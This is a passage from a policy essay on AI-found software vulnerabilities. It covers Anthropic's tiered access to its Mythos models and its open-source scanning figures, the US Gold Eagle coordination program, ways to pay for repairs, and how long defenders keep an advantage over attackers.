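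In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Ten days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available, and by August it was offering Mythos 5 again. Still, a defender who relies on restricted access can lose it suddenly. Nobody can withdraw the contest's published code this way, though most of the systems also need a commercial model to work well.

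Anthropic has since separated access to the model from access to its results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes several levels:

- Glasswing partners can use Mythos directly if they meet strict security requirements.
- Security professionals whom Anthropic has vetted can use its less powerful models with fewer restrictions. The company planned to give them some access to Mythos-class models later.
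- Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't ask the model to write an exploit.
- Other security companies are building Mythos 5 into their products in a similar way.

This leaks much less than publishing a whole flaw-finding system. But attackers can still use a list of flaws if other people run the same code, so the protection depends on customers scanning only software they are responsible for.

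### Scanning open-source projects directly

Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for the year to November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that its models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
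| Patched | 629 |

The models' findings are usually right (reviewers confirmed 94% of those they checked), but there are too few people to check them and fix the flaws. By May 22, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. From then until November, Anthropic sent about 149 reports a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if no more were reported. The backlog is probably somewhat smaller than this, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and some reports don't need a fix.

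Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Others want more, and in October 2026 the company launched OSS Scanner for them. Projects that sign up get free scans and are emailed the results without waiting for human review. Maintainers can tell Anthropic which parts to test, which inputs to distrust and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports. The usual 90-day deadline before publication applies only if Anthropic later confirms the flaw.

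Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that professional testers checked 97 findings that an early version of the scanning system had rated high or critical. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. An engineer at OpenSSL, whose encryption software much of the internet uses, said that Anthropic's reports were as good as people's and sometimes better.

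That is a much better result than curl's, where maintainers accepted only five of 45 findings as vulnerabilities, but the two tests measured different things. The professional testers saw only findings that the scanner had rated serious. Nearly all of the curl findings were minor, and curl's maintainers applied their own standard of what matters to users.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for established, important projects that already keep up with reports of serious flaws. This restriction is sensible, because a project with one tired volunteer doesn't need unreviewed reports to arrive faster. But it excludes many of the projects that most need help.

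### Can the government coordinate the findings?

When several companies scan the same software, they can waste effort finding and checking the same flaws. The US government launched Gold Eagle in July 2026 to reduce this duplication and help decide which flaws to fix first. The program brings together federal agencies, infrastructure companies and open-source organizations. The Treasury Department houses it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

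In August, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) introduced a tool for the program. The tool identifies duplicate reports and helps people confirm real ones (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). In Anthropic's test of 97 findings, 11% were duplicates. If that is typical, removing duplicates would save a useful but modest amount of work. The savings could be larger if many companies scan the same projects.

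Gold Eagle doesn't order anyone to fix a flaw. The White House said the program would use the government's "existing authorities and resources", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, so it did not come with new money for repairs. Critics doubt that better coordination will be enough:

- Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues that the government and most private organizations still lack basic processes for handling flaws.
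- Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, considered the government's promises overblown, though they thought the program could help organizations set priorities.
- Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO Media &amp; Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that getting companies to take part could be one of the program's biggest challenges.

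Companies have some reason to hesitate. At launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A collection of unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to attackers. The executive order behind the program also gives a consulting role to the head of the National Security Agency, which develops its own exploits. One leaked in 2017, and attackers used it in the WannaCry ransomware attack.

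Coordination also needs experienced staff. DiMolfetta (2026) reports that CISA's vulnerability response chief, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws, was leaving for another job after nearly six years. One departure doesn't show that the agency can't do the work, but it came at a bad time. There is little public evidence so far about how many flaws organizations have fixed because of Gold Eagle.

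### Paying people to make repairs

The best evidence that labor is the bottleneck comes from companies that fix their own code. In the three weeks after Claude Security's launch, business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By late May, open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of this gap to the companies controlling their own code, since open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The two groups of flaws may also differ in severity and difficulty.

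Paying for repairs could cost less than a large contest. If each of the 4,458 unrepaired flaws took ten hours to fix at $100 an hour, the total would be about $4.5 million. At 40 hours each, it would be about $18 million, still less than the $29.5 million in prizes offered by the AI Cyber Challenge. The hard part is finding people who know the code well enough, because training them takes more than a week even with a grant.

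Current funding only partly addresses this. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organizations through Project Glasswing, and in August 2026 it announced a further $35 million to patch flaws, automate repairs and make software resistant to whole classes of attack. TNW (2026) noted that the second fund aims at the real bottleneck. But the $35 million consists of credits for using Claude, which can help a maintainer draft and test a patch but can't pay for the time to review it.

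An established foundation may be able to use such help better than a lone volunteer. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, received detailed results from Mythos scans of two projects. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how it then began scanning its projects more widely with a donation from Anthropic. The foundation calls this work in progress, so it is too early to say how much safer its software has become.

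A contract for repairs could solve some of the problems with an ordinary grant. A sponsor could pay for a maintainer's hours, agree on which flaws to handle first, and check every few months how many the project had resolved. Closing an unimportant report with a good explanation should count as resolving it, because maintainers would otherwise have a reason to write unnecessary patches.

### How long does a head start last?

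Early access helps only until attackers get comparable models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

Other leading companies caught up at the fast end of that range. In December 2026, eight months after Project Glasswing began, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest simulated attack built by the UK's AI Security Institute. These models have safeguards against misuse, so their existence doesn't mean every criminal can use them freely.

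Cheaper models may matter more to ordinary attackers. In August, XBOW reported that several of them, including Z.ai's freely downloadable GLM-5.2, performed strongly on many hacking tasks. Six months earlier, such models had struggled with moderately complex tasks. Mythos was still more capable on a single attempt, but an attacker can run a cheap model many times for the price of one Mythos attempt. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said that with enough time, cheaper models can overtake the leading ones. XBOW sells automated security tests, but its finding fits other evidence that Chinese models are close behind.

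A head start of six to 12 months is short compared with the time needed to clear the backlog. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would fix about 600 of Anthropic's reported flaws in six months and 1,200 in a year. Once a patch is released, users also have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. In June, the Atlantic Council described how Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. A user who waits a month to update doesn't benefit from the software maker's early access during that month.

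Some experts expect attackers to stay ahead for longer than any head start from early access would last. In March, Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, predicted "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two". *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, expected at least two to three years of upheaval. Both now work for security companies, which benefit when customers are worried. If they are roughly right, early access is useful for fixing the most important software first, but defenders will still need to repair software and install the fixes faster.

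### Which instrument fits which problem?

A prize makes the most sense when people can measure success but don't know who can achieve it. CSET notes that competitions also let an agency test prototypes before a major purchase, but aren't meant to replace ordinary research funding.

| Instrument | Fits best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge prize | The goal is measurable, but the best solver or method is unknown | Nobody may use the winning tool |
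| Research grant | The work needs money early and success is hard to define in advance | The sponsor pays even if the work fails |
| Purchase | A tool already works and a defender is ready to run it | The tool may soon become obsolete |
| Early access | A powerful model exists and the recipients can fix their own software | The advantage lasts only until others catch up |
| Free scanning | Maintainers have time to handle more reports | Findings pile up where nobody has time |
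| Government coordination | Many groups find the same flaws or need shared priorities | Coordinators can't make the repairs themselves |
| Payment to maintainers | The flaws are known but there is too little labor to fix them | Few people know each project's code |

For example, software that can tell a correct patch from one that merely passes the tests would be a good subject for a prize. Maintainers would benefit from it, a sponsor could measure its accuracy on new patches that experts have judged, and any university, company or small team might find the best method. If the winning software works, the sponsor could pay projects to install it.

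Fixing the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has already reported doesn't require another search for talent. The maintainers know what the flaws are and often have a suggested patch. A sponsor who wants the flaws fixed this year should pay for the maintainers' time.
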